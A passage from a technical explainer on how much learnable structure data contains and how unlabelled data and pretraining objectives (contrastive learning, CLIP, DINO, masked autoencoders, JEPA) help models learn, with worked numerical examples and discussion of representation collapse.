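Here E is the loss that no amount of data can remove, D₀ sets the scale, and b, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the loss approaches E. The area above the final loss is

S = ∫₀ᴰ [(D₀/u)ᵇ − (D₀/D)ᵇ] du

= D₀ᵇ D¹⁻ᵇ / (1 − b) − D₀ᵇ D¹⁻ᵇ

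= b/(1 − b) × D₀ᵇ × D¹⁻ᵇ.

E has dropped out, so the unpredictable part of the data does not affect the result. The formula also assumes that the model trains on exactly as many tokens as the dataset contains, which minimises the total description length when computing is plentiful. If slightly more training lowers the loss by a small amount, the area grows by that amount for every token already used in training, while the encoded dataset shrinks by the same amount for every token in it. These two changes cancel when the two numbers of tokens are equal.

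With b = 0.3, ten times as much data contains 10⁰·⁷, or about five, times as much structure, so the structure per token halves. With b = 0.7, it contains only twice as much structure. A small exponent therefore means that there is still more to find, although engineers usually regard it as bad news because the loss falls slowly. Bialek and colleagues described this power-law growth in structure. Their predictive information is the whole area between the loss curve and E, and the epiplexity estimate is a fraction b of it. The remainder is structure that the model has not yet found when training ends.

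### Measurements on text, chess, images and video

Finzi and colleagues first used the more rigorous teacher-and-student method to compare 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. They limited computation to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and models to 160 million parameters. The text had the most epiplexity, followed by the chess games. The images had the most total information but the least epiplexity, because over 99% of their information was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

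Each token in this experiment was one character of text or one grey pixel, which both take about a byte, so the comparison is roughly fair per byte. But the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and the network read them row by row as if they were sentences. The compute limit was also millions of times smaller than the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, and models generally find more structure with more compute.

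To reach larger scales, Finzi and colleagues used scaling laws that other researchers had fitted for text in 2022 and for images and video in 2020. They estimated the structure in a trillion tokens of each, assuming 10²⁵ computing operations. The table instead gives the limits their formulas imply for unlimited computing, converted into bytes and bits. For text, the value at 10²⁵ operations is about 12% below this limit.

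| A trillion tokens of | Exponent b | Learnable structure | Random part, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.285 | 11 gigabytes | 2.7 |
| Images, 32 × 32 codes | 0.560 | 1.7 gigabytes | 4.8 |
| Images, 16 × 16 codes | 0.441 | 1.7 gigabytes | 6.1 |
| Video, 16 × 16 × 16 codes | 0.718 | 0.9 gigabytes | 1.7 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.399 | 0.6 gigabytes | 3.3 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.820 | 0.4 gigabytes | 3.9 |
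| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.566 | 0.2 gigabytes | 4.5 |

Text has more than six times as much structure as any other data type in the table, but that structure is still only about 3% of its total information. The rest of the table is less certain. As the resolution rises, the exponent for raw pixels goes from 0.57 to 0.82 and then to 0.40 for no obvious reason, which suggests the fits are rough.

The "codes" in the table are a different way of turning pictures into tokens. A separate network, trained beforehand, replaces each patch of a picture with the number of the most similar entry in a fixed list. Finzi and colleagues found that this greatly increases the epiplexity of images. By the formula, it rises about fourfold at 16 by 16 and nearly threefold at 32 by 32. They attribute this to codes discarding fine detail, which leaves the model to learn mainly what the picture shows. (Predicting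 representations instead of pixels has a similar purpose.) But each code covers more of a picture than a pixel does, so a trillion codes describe far more pictures than a trillion pixels. The estimate also leaves out whatever the separate network had to learn to make the codes.

The same formula roughly estimates how much structure the world's data contains. It gives about 660 gigabytes for Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens of usable text, but only about 7 gigabytes for the 1,350 trillion tokens of online video, because an exponent of 0.718 means that extra data soon adds very little. Counting a thousand times as many tokens for the same video would raise the video figure only sevenfold.

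The figure for video is unreliable because it extrapolates a 2020 fit on short, very low-resolution clips to more than a thousand times the data in the table. If larger models on sharper video had the same exponent as text, with D₀ unchanged, the figure would rise from 7 gigabytes to more than 1,000, and video would overtake text. The amount that can be learned from the world's video therefore depends much more on this exponent than on the number of cameras.

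### Is redundancy good or bad for learning?

Video had less epiplexity than images at the same resolution, which Finzi and colleagues attribute to redundancy between frames. The Next Web's account of LeCun's case for video also describes video as redundant, but "dense with how the world works". Redundancy is arguably what makes video learnable, because a model can predict one part of a recording from another only if the two have something in common, which parts of static do not.

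Both positions can be right, because they concern different quantities. Redundancy is how much a recording shrinks once one can predict it. Epiplexity is the length of the program that predicts it. Footage of the empty room is almost entirely redundant, but a very short program can predict it. Learning requires some redundancy, but a highly redundant recording may contain little to learn.

Video also compares better with images when structure is measured per compressed bit instead of per token. Video has a little over half as much structure per token as images made of 16 by 16 codes, but only about a quarter as much randomness, so structure makes up about 0.45% of the information in the video and 0.22% of that in the images.

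A short program can also be very useful. One rule about falling may account for thousands of clips of falling bottles, cups and keys. The rule takes few bits to state and applies to every new object. Once a model has found it, later clips add little epiplexity, but the rule is no less valuable to a robot. The measurements do give us reason not to infer equal amounts of knowledge from equal numbers of bytes. A four-year-old's eyes and a language model's training set both provide about 10¹⁴ bytes, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how much the child or the model can learn from the data.

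More computing can even reduce the amount of structure a learner extracts. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues applied rule 54 for 64 steps. Networks that predicted the final row directly extracted more structure as their computing budget grew, probably by learning to recognise moving patterns and the results of their collisions. Above a certain budget, networks that wrote out 16 intermediate stages did better, and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly. These networks had probably found the short rule and were applying it. A learner with enormous computing power might likewise replace everything it knew about bottles and cups with a simulation of basic physics. Finzi and colleagues expect this to remain out of reach for natural data, so that extra computing will normally reveal more structure.

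They also stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whatever that structure concerns, so a high score does not guarantee better results on any particular task. In their ranking, chess games scored higher than small images, but someone who wants to sort photographs should still train on the images.

### How much a model can store

A model can use learnable structure only if it has the capacity to store it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small language models on random sequences, which contain nothing to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model could encode a sequence in 100 bits, it must have stored the other 604. They added up the stored bits and repeated the training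 with more and more sequences until the total stopped growing.

The amount of data the models stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. This figure is a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to use the weights. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of a weight's bits hold no retrievable data.

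This changes a calculation by Graves and Ranzato, who assumed 32 bits per weight when they argued that a network with 30 million weights could not memorise the pixels of ImageNet. At 3.6 bits per weight, such a network would hold about 108 million bits instead of about a billion. That is still more than enough for ImageNet's labels, which take up 12.8 million bits, but less than one four-thousandth of the bits in its pixels.

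Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. On larger datasets, the models memorised individual passages less and their loss on new text began to fall. One explanation is that a model without room for every example must save space by storing what the examples share. If so, a data stream much larger than the model is an advantage, provided it contains shared patterns.

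Other experiments give different capacities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on models that learned invented facts, and treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and obtained only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The amount a network can store evidently depends on its design, its training and the kind of data.

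At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or 450 gigabytes. This estimate assumes that the rate holds for a model 50,000 times larger than any in the experiment. If it does, the model could store less than half a percent of 10¹⁴ bytes, whether they come from a child's optic nerves or from a library of text.

The model does not need to store all 10¹⁴ bytes. If they are 30 trillion tokens of text, the scaling law for text implies that their random part is about 9.5 terabytes, 21 times the model's capacity, and their learnable structure is about 130 gigabytes. The model could not memorise its training data, but it could hold all the structure and have capacity left over. At 0.8 bits per parameter, its capacity would be only 100 gigabytes, and the structure would not quite fit unless the area method has overestimated it by as much as it usually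 does.

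## When unlabelled data can stand in for labels

A model large enough to capture all the structure in its training data may still learn nothing about the question someone wants answered. How much it can learn about that question from inputs alone depends on how the inputs relate to the labels, and theorists have reached very different conclusions by assuming different relationships.

### When labels only have to name the groups

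Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover studied the most favourable case in two papers of 1995 and 1996. For example, a factory might have thousands of bearings, half of them sound and half worn, with one vibration reading from each. If the readings of each class follow a bell curve, a plot of all the readings shows the sum of the two curves. Only one pair of bell curves adds up to that sum, so with enough unlabelled readings an engineer can work out both curves and the best boundary between them. Labels are then needed only to identify which curve belongs to the worn bearings.

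*Unlabeled data* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2008) describes this as reducing classification to a simple test between hypotheses, here the two possible ways of naming the curves. The excess error, the error beyond what a perfect learner would make, then falls exponentially with the number of labels.

If the two curves are about 2.6 standard deviations apart, the best boundary misclassifies 10% of bearings, and no method can do better. Now a mechanic inspects one bearing chosen at random. With a probability of 90% its reading is on the usual side for its class, the learner names the curves correctly, and the error is 10%. Otherwise the learner swaps the names and gets 90% of bearings wrong. The average error is

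0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%.

With three labels, the learner can take a majority vote. It swaps the names only if at least two of the three bearings have misleading readings, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. A swap adds 80 percentage points to the error, so the average error is 10% + 0.028 × 80% = 12.2%. The average falls to 10.7% with five labels and 10.2% with seven. Each extra pair of labels removes about 70% of the remaining error above 10%.

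Hinton's worry that labels carry few bits does not apply here, because the labels only have to settle one yes-or-no question. But the engineer has to know in advance that the curves are bell-shaped. If each class could have a curve of any shape, there would be countless ways to split the plot in two, and the engineer could not tell from the unlabelled readings which was right.

### How little is guaranteed without assumptions

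*Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) examines how much unlabelled data helps if one assumes nothing about how labels relate to inputs. Its simplest task is to find a threshold on a line. For example, a component might work at every temperature up to some limit and fail above it, and the task would be to find that limit from labelled trials.

A learner with only the labels can place the boundary at the highest temperature known to be safe. A learner that is also given how often each temperature occurs can place it between that temperature and the lowest one that caused a failure, with half of the cases in the gap on each side. For an error below 1% with 95% confidence, 300 labels are enough for the first learner and 185 for the second. As the required confidence rises, the number of labels for the first learner approaches twice the number for the second. Ben-David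 and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than the second learner, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

The proof stretches or compresses parts of the temperature axis until the temperatures are evenly spread. This works for any distribution, so every distribution ends up looking the same. The limit could still be anywhere, so the distribution doesn't help locate it.

Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that the saving is at most a constant factor for every family of rules, not just thresholds. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi argued the opposite in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (2013). *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (2019) points out that the earlier results ignore how the saving depends on the VC dimension, a standard measure of a family's flexibility. A factor of two for thresholds is therefore weak evidence about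 neural networks, which are far more flexible.

### The cluster assumption

The most common way to link inputs to labels is to assume that the inputs fall into groups whose members have the same label, or at least labels that change only gradually within the group. This cluster assumption is weaker than Castelli and Cover's, because the groups can have any shape.

Singh and colleagues showed that the value of unlabelled data then depends on the gap between groups. Suppose 100 labelled points are scattered over a square with sides of length 1. Neighbouring points are about 0.1 apart. A million unlabelled points would be about 0.001 apart. If the gap is 0.3 wide, the labelled points alone reveal it and the unlabelled ones add little. If it is 0.01 wide, only the unlabelled points reveal it, and they help. If it is 0.0001 wide, neither set does. (These figures leave out the constants in the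 theorem.)

Groups can also overlap, and the data are denser where they do. With enough unlabelled data, a learner can locate the overlap. Singh and colleagues found that if the overlap is wide enough, the advantage persists however many labels there are. For a quantity that depends on four inputs and changes gradually within each group, halving the squared error takes about 8 times as many labels if the groups are known and 16 times as many if they are not.

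The amount of unlabelled data required is a serious obstacle. The proof requires far more than n²ᵈ unlabelled points for n labels and d input dimensions. With 100 labels, n²ᵈ is 10⁸ in two dimensions but 10⁴⁰ in ten, far more than anyone could collect, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions. Fewer points might be enough, because the proof doesn't show that this many are necessary, but nobody is likely to find the groups by looking for gaps between raw images. A practical method needs some further idea of which images belong together.

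Knowing the groups may not help much either. Ben-David and colleagues show that, under one strict version of the cluster assumption, knowing them reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of about d. But d is large for photographs, so the saving there could still be enormous.

Some methods go wrong even when each class forms its own group. A popular rule is to put the boundary where the data are sparsest. Ben-David and colleagues tried it on two bell curves, one centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the other at 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The sparsest point lies too far towards the wider curve. If the classes are equally common, a boundary there misclassifies 10.7% of cases, against 8.5% for the best boundary. (Their paper gives 0.21 and 0.17 because it adds the two classes' error rates instead of averaging them.) When both curves have a standard deviation of 1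 and their centres are 2 apart, the best boundary is at the densest point of the combined data. A search for a gap would miss this boundary, but someone who knew that the data came from two bell curves could still find it.

A worse failure occurs when the groups in the data have little or nothing to do with the distinction the learner is meant to make. Suppose a hospital's scans come from two machines that produce visibly different images, and half of the patients scanned on each machine have a disease. The scans form two clear groups, one for each machine. A learner that uses labels only to name the groups will be wrong half the time, however many labels it gets. If 60% of the first machine's patients had the disease and 40% of the second's, the same learner would be right 60% of the time, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that the learner had begun to recognise the disease.

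### Causes and effects

We can sometimes tell in advance whether unlabelled inputs are likely to be informative. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) argues that they help when they are effects of the label but not when they are its causes.

A handwritten digit is the effect of a person's decision to write that digit. Images of sevens resemble each other because they have the same kind of cause, so many unlabelled digits together should show groups that match the labels.

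In gene splicing, by contrast, the input is the cause. A cell copies a gene, cuts out some stretches and joins up the rest, and the task is to predict the cuts from the DNA sequence. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that a mechanism such as the cell's splicing machinery is independent of its inputs. For example, the basic machinery has stayed much the same through evolution, while the sequences differ between species. Under this assumption, more unlabelled sequences would teach a learner about the sequences but nothing about how the cell splices them. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) states the strongest form of this conclusion, which is that learning from unlabelled inputs should be impossible when all the inputs are causes, but is possible in principle when they are effects.

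Schölkopf and colleagues tested the idea on results that others had published. In one set of experiments, which predicted numbers rather than classes, they judged seven datasets to have inputs that were effects. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven (p = 0.0156, the smallest value their test can give with seven datasets). It usually helped little on nine datasets whose inputs were causes (p = 0.65). Two collections of classification datasets showed the same pattern, but they contained only one and three datasets whose inputs were causes. The judgements about cause and effect were also subjective, and a high p-value on nine datasets does not show that unlabelled data has no benefit there. Schölkopf and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports later studies with similar results for language processing.

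The threshold example shows that "impossible" is slightly too strong. The distribution of temperatures carried no information about the limit, but it reduced the number of labels needed by up to half because it showed where mistakes would be most frequent. The causal argument rules out learning the rule from the inputs, but not reducing the number of labels needed to learn it.

The direction of causation is not always clear. A dog on a beach causes the photograph, but the label comes from an annotator who saw only the photograph. The direction is often clearer for instrument readings, because people usually install sensors to detect a condition that affects the readings. For example, wear causes a bearing to vibrate. By this argument, unlabelled sensor data should often be useful.

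### Image changes as hidden supervision

Contrastive learning, a form of self-supervised learning, teaches a network which images belong together without using labels. It makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping, recolouring or blurring it, then trains the network to represent copies of the same photograph similarly and copies of different photographs differently. Although the network never receives labels such as "dog" or "car", it learns to give photographs of the same kind of object similar representations.

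Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, explain that a network can group images by class without labels because altered copies of different images can look alike. Close crops of two cars may each show a tyre, for example. The network has to place each crop near other crops of the same car, and the two tyres look almost the same, so the cars end up near each other. A third car with a headlight like the second's joins them. Crops of cars rarely look like crops of pens, so no such chain connects the two classes.

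The strength of the changes therefore matters. If they are too weak, copies of different cars never look alike and the chains do not form. The classes mix if the changes are too strong, because a tiny blurred crop could come from a car or a pen. Success at the training task also does not guarantee a useful representation unless someone has chosen suitable pairs. Zhang and colleagues construct pairs of images for which training succeeds perfectly by its own measure, with matched copies together and everything else evenly spread out, but a classifier built on the representation does no better than guessing.

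That choice draws on human knowledge. Recolouring every photograph trains the network to ignore colour, which is reasonable for recognising dogs but not for judging whether fruit is ripe. A label describes one picture, whereas a rule such as "colour does not matter" applies to the whole collection. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that different changes train a network to ignore different things, and that each set suits some tasks better than others. *Amortised Invariance Learning for Contrastive Self-Supervision* (2023) gives the example of object recognition and pose estimation, which need different changes. Researchers have years of experience with ordinary photographs, but for audio and other less familiar data they often have to try many combinations, pretraining a network with each and testing it on a later task. If that task has labels, they have influenced the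 choice of changes used in pretraining, which is supposed to be label-free.

There is evidence that this dependence weakens at scale. Altered images provide more training examples and also teach the network to ignore the alterations. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) tested a version of training that kept the first effect without enforcing the second, and argues that large-scale training does not need alterations designed for a particular kind of data. It also found that the usual alterations, which researchers had tuned on ImageNet, could harm performance on other tasks.

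The success of contrastive learning depends on the design of the network as well as the choice of changes to the data. *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 result that assumptions about the data alone cannot account for this success. The paper proves a bound that needs no specific assumptions about the data. Roughly, the error on the later task is at most the sum of the contrastive loss, an error from limited data, and a "discrepancy" term. Showing that the discrepancy is small for a given task still requires assumptions about the data or the network.

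### Guarantees from 2026

Several recent theorems do promise a saving in labels. Oberman (2026), in *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization*, turns the chains of similar images into a graph. Two images have a strong link if both are likely to arise as altered versions of the same original, and labels spread along the links. With n labels, the expected error is at most

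C/n + R.

R measures the links between images with different labels, and is zero if the changes never mix classes. C grows with the number of separate pieces in the graph, since labels cannot spread from one piece to another. Changes that are too weak increase C by leaving the graph in many pieces, while changes that are too strong increase R by linking images from different classes.

The usual error bound for supervised learning shrinks as 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many labels, whereas reducing the C/n term tenfold takes only 10 times as many. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of unlabelled data, because the 1/√n rate allows for tasks that no rule can solve perfectly. Ben-David and colleagues' threshold learner, which assumes that a perfect threshold exists, has an error proportional to 1/n without unlabelled data.

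Oberman's theorem also requires the pieces to be similar in size. If one is much smaller than the rest, as rare faults might be in a stream of machine readings, the rate can fall back towards 1/√n. The theorem covers only the unlabelled images already in the collection, not new ones. In a controlled experiment, the classification error kept falling with more labels instead of levelling off at R, so the bound was too high for that measure.

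Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, calculate exactly how many unlabelled examples are worth one labelled example in a much simpler model. Pretraining is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. A linear formula then predicts the label from the directions kept. The data follow bell curves and vary more in one direction than in the others.

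Suppose each example has 1,000 measurements and the special direction has twice the variance of the rest. With up to about 1,000 unlabelled examples, the analysis learns nothing about that direction. Above this threshold, the match between the estimated and true directions (the squared cosine of the angle between them) rises quickly at first:

| Unlabelled examples | Match with the true direction |
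|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.98 |

Njaradi and colleagues found that, in a broad range of conditions, an extra unlabelled example reduces the error more than an extra labelled one. When unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are scarce, keeping only a few directions works best. However, finding the special direction is useless if the label does not depend on it, much as identifying the scanner does not help to diagnose the disease.

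They saw a similar pattern in language models that classified the sentiment of sentences. With 2,000 labelled sentences, models pretrained for longer benefited from keeping fewer directions. With only about 100, keeping many worked better, which they attribute to a weak match between the task and the directions that vary most.

Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) prove in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* that better pretrained models need fewer examples for a later task. Their theorem takes the quality of the pretrained model as given, so it does not settle whether unlabelled data can produce a good one.

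### Checking with a label curve

These assumptions are hard to verify for a new dataset, but one can measure their combined effect by training two copies of a network, one pretrained and one with random weights, on 1%, 10% and 100% of the available labels and plotting their accuracy on the same test set against the number of labels. The vertical distance between the curves is the accuracy gained from pretraining, and the horizontal distance is the number of labels it replaces. If the pretrained network reaches 80% accuracy with 1,000 labels and the other needs 5,000, pretraining has replaced 4,000 labels at that level of accuracy.

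If the curves meet, pretraining saves labels but does not raise the accuracy that supervised training can reach with enough labels. Singh and colleagues' theory predicts this when the labelled examples become dense enough to reveal the groups by themselves. The curves can even cross. *Phenomenon-Graph JEPA* (2026) tested contactless sensing of heartbeat and breathing under two training procedures. In one, pretraining's advantage shrank from 7.6 points with about 1% of the labels to 1.4 points with all of them. In the other, pretraining was ahead with up to 10% of the labels, but supervised training was ahead with half or more.

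Curves can also meet because the test leaves little room for improvement. *A Systematic Evaluation of Self-Supervised Learning for Label-Efficient Sleep Staging* (2025) partly attributes the smaller gains with many labels to both methods approaching the practical ceiling for scoring sleep recordings. A harder test might still have shown a difference between them.

Small samples make it hard to tell where the two curves meet. In *SLICES* (2026), a benchmark of intensive-care records, the lead alternated between the two methods on one mortality task once they had more than 5% of the labels. At 5%, each training sample contained only 31 to 43 deaths, so the test is worth repeating with several random samples. *SLICES* also did not test two of its other supervised methods on the smaller label sets. The supervised curve should come from the best method for each number of labels, which may not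 be the pretrained network.

Sometimes the gap between the curves widens as labels are added. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) compared ten pretrained models of brain recordings with copies trained from random weights, and found that the benefit of pretraining generally grew with the number of labels. The proposed explanation is that the pretrained models needed a fair number of labels before they could apply what they had learned to a particular task. If the gap is still growing when the labels run out, the plot cannot show whether a larger labelled set would close it.

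## Choosing what the model has to predict

A label curve measures the result of a pretraining run, but an engineer has to choose the training objective before the run starts. An objective consists of an input, a target and a loss, which is the number that training reduces. The model can ignore anything that does not affect the loss, so the choice of objective also determines what it discards. The photograph of Bruno on the beach and its caption can illustrate all the common objectives.

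### Filling in the data itself

In next-token prediction, the input is the text so far and the target is the token that follows. The network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. If the text so far is "Bruno finally meets the" and the next token is "sea", a network that gives "sea" a probability of 20% has a loss of log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 2.3 bits, and one that gives it 80% has a loss of 0.3 bits. Every token in a text serves as a target in turn, so this objective discards very little, and a misprint adds as much to the loss as an equally surprising fact.

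The same method works on images turned into sequences of pixels, but it takes a lot of computing. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that generative image models can learn good representations but need more than ten times as much computing as contrastive models of the same quality.

A masked autoencoder (MAE) fills gaps anywhere in a picture. The training program cuts Bruno's photograph into squares, hides most of them and gives the rest to an encoder, the network that produces the representation. A second network, the decoder, fills in the hidden squares from that representation. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones. After training, the engineer discards the decoder and keeps the encoder.

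A network trained with squared error learns to predict a blur when the answer is uncertain. If a hidden pixel at the edge of Bruno's ear is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), guessing either colour gives an average loss of 0.5, while guessing grey (0.5) gives 0.25. A model that assigns probabilities can avoid the blur by giving black and white 50% each.

Video needs a different pattern of hidden squares, because a network can often copy them from the previous frame. Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026) explain in *LeVJEPA* that VideoMAE, the video version of the method, prevents this by hiding the same squares in every frame, and can then hide 90% to 95% of the clip.

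A network trained to reconstruct data can ignore little of the detail in it. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) points out that two image patches can show the same thing and still differ in hundreds of pixels because of lighting, texture or compression.

### Picking out the match

Contrastive learning avoids reconstruction by having the network match altered copies of the same photograph. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, describe a widely copied version called SimCLR. An encoder turns each copy into a representation, and a small extra network shortens this to a list of 128 numbers. The similarity s of two lists is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For copy i and its match j, the loss is

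loss = −ln [ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ],

where k runs over every other copy in the batch, including the match. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity.

Suppose the network has one crop of Bruno and must find its match among four candidates, with τ = 0.5:

| Candidate | Similarity s | exp(s/0.5) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
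| Another crop of Bruno | 0.9 | 6.05 | 53.7% |
| A different dog | 0.6 | 3.32 | 29.5% |
| A boat | 0.1 | 1.22 | 10.8% |
| A plate of pasta | −0.2 | 0.67 | 6.0% |

The four exponentials add up to 11.26, so the match's share is 6.05/11.26 = 0.537 and the loss is −ln 0.537 = 0.62. Training reduces the loss by turning the two crops of Bruno towards each other and the three other pictures away. The push on each non-matching picture is proportional to its share, so the other dog receives 64% of the total push. With τ = 0.1, the match's share would be 95% and the loss only 0.05, but the other dog would receive 99% of the remaining push. This is awkward because a person would put the two dogs in the same class, while the loss treats every other photograph as a wrong answer, whatever it shows.

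Chen and colleagues used up to 8,192 photographs in a batch, which gave each copy one match and 16,382 wrong answers, or negative examples. They also found that a network can do very well at this task without learning much, because crops from the same photograph usually have similar colours and a count of the colours is enough to tell many photographs apart. Random recolouring removes this shortcut. When they made the recolouring eight times stronger, the network's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while a supervised network's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.7%.

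CLIP replaces the second copy of the photograph with its caption. One encoder processes the images, another processes the text, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length. A batch of 32,768 pairs allows more than a billion combinations of image and caption, of which 32,768 are right. The loss has the same form as before, but it now trains the model to find the caption for each image and the image for each caption. Afterwards the model can classify a new photograph without further training by comparing it with short texts that name the possible classes.

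Radford and colleagues first trained the network to predict the caption word by word. This is hard, because the person who posted Bruno's photograph could just as well have written "First day of the holidays". A simpler network that predicted which words occurred, in any order, learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times as fast. Replacing word prediction with matching images to captions made learning another four times as fast. They then trained the matching network on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web.

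CLIP is weakly supervised, but Radford and colleagues note that the terminology is confused. Four earlier projects that learned about images from accompanying text called their methods unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. The captions limit what the model learns. To match a photo with the caption "Bruno finally meets the sea", the network needs to recognise a dog and the sea, but it doesn't need to work out how far apart they are. This may be one reason CLIP's descendants did worse than DINOv3 at estimating distances.

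### Predicting a representation

DINO, the 2021 predecessor of DINOv3, learns from matching crops without negative examples. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, train two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. The teacher receives two large crops of a photograph, and the student receives those and several small ones. Both networks turn each crop into probabilities for a fixed number of categories that nobody has defined. If the teacher gives category k a probability of Tₖ for one crop and the student gives it Sₖ for another, the loss is

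−Σₖ Tₖ ln Sₖ.

From a crop of Bruno's tail, the student must therefore reproduce the output that the teacher gives for most of the dog and the beach. Training adjusts only the student. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

teacher ← 0.996 × teacher + 0.004 × student.

The first factor rises towards 1 during training. At the start, the teacher is roughly an average of the student's last 250 versions. Caron and colleagues found that this average was more accurate than the current student throughout training, so it provided better targets. DINO tends to discard whatever differs between crops, including exact positions. It also tends to discard exact colours, because the program recolours the crops.

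A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) fills in hidden parts of the data, as MAE does, but it predicts their representations. In the image version Litman describes, the program hides part of Bruno's photograph, such as the square with the head. A context encoder turns the visible part (the context) into a representation, and a target encoder does the same for the hidden part (the target). A predictor network then estimates the target's representation from the context's, and the loss is the distance between this estimate and the target's actual representation. The representation of the head can include the fact that it belongs to a dog facing left and leave out the individual hairs. In video, the context can be the beginning of a clip and the target can be what follows.

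The loss affects both encoders. The context encoder has to keep whatever helps predict the hidden part, and the target encoder has to produce a representation that can be predicted from the context. A JEPA therefore discards details that can't be predicted from the rest of the picture, even if a later task needs them. To handle cases where several continuations are possible, LeCun's general design adds an extra input that selects one.

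Some researchers use the name more broadly. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) applies it to any method that predicts the representation of one view of the data from another while preventing the representations from becoming useless. This definition also includes methods such as DINO.

### Collapse and its remedies

When a network produces its own targets, it can reduce the loss to zero by giving every image the same representation. This failure, called complete collapse, leaves the representation with no information about the image. In dimensional collapse, representations still differ, but only along a few directions, so most of the numbers in each representation are redundant. MAE does not have this problem because its targets are real pixels, which the network cannot change.

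The loss alone does not reveal collapse, since a collapsed network can have an excellent loss. One can instead test the representation on a labelled task, or calculate its effective rank, which estimates how many directions the representations really use. Let pᵢ be direction i's share of the total spread. (The spreads are the singular values of the table of representations.) The effective rank is

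exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four directions with equal shares of the spread give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

With negative examples, complete collapse produces a high loss. If all four candidates in the example with Bruno had the same representation, each would have a share of one quarter and the loss would be ln 4 = 1.39, more than twice the 0.62 calculated above. With 16,382 negatives, the loss would be 9.7. The drawback is that the program must compare each image with many others, some of which show the same kind of thing.

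DINO relies on its slowly changing teacher instead. When Caron and colleagues used an exact copy of the current student as the teacher, a classifier that looked up the most similar labelled images was right 0.1% of the time, chance level for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy rose to 66.6% with a copy from the previous pass through the data and to 72.8% with the running average. DINO also needs two adjustments to the teacher's output. "Centering" subtracts a running average of the scores so that no category can dominate, and "sharpening" concentrates the probability on a few categories. When either was removed, the student matched the teacher perfectly, but the teacher's output was the same for every image. Without centering, the teacher put every image in one category, and without sharpening, it gave every category the same probability.

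De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, offer a theory of why some JEPAs collapse early in training and others do not. Near collapse, all representations are close to zero, and the question is whether they grow or shrink. In the simplest version, each network just multiplies its input by a number. Let the predictor multiply by p, and let r measure how much the context reveals about the target. The loss then makes the representation grow at a rate proportional to rp and shrink at a rate proportional to p². The ratio is

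rp / p² = r / p,

and the network escapes collapse only if this is greater than 1. With r = 0.8, a predictor that starts at 0.5 has a ratio of 1.6 and learns. One that starts at 1 has a ratio of 0.8 and collapses. De Melo Costa and colleagues found the predicted boundary in experiments with more than 800 configurations, mostly simple networks that learned from tables of data.

In this theory, the speed at which the teacher follows the student affects how quickly the network escapes, but not whether it does. This seems to conflict with Caron and colleagues' results, in which accuracy ranged from chance to 72.8% depending on the choice of teacher. However, their method, DINO, uses a different loss, and the theory describes only the start of training.

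LeJEPA trains without a separate teacher. Balestriero and LeCun instead add a penalty that pushes the representations in each batch toward a round cloud with a bell-curve distribution in every direction. They prove that this shape is best in the sense of having the lowest worst-case error, assuming nobody knows which tasks the model will have to solve.

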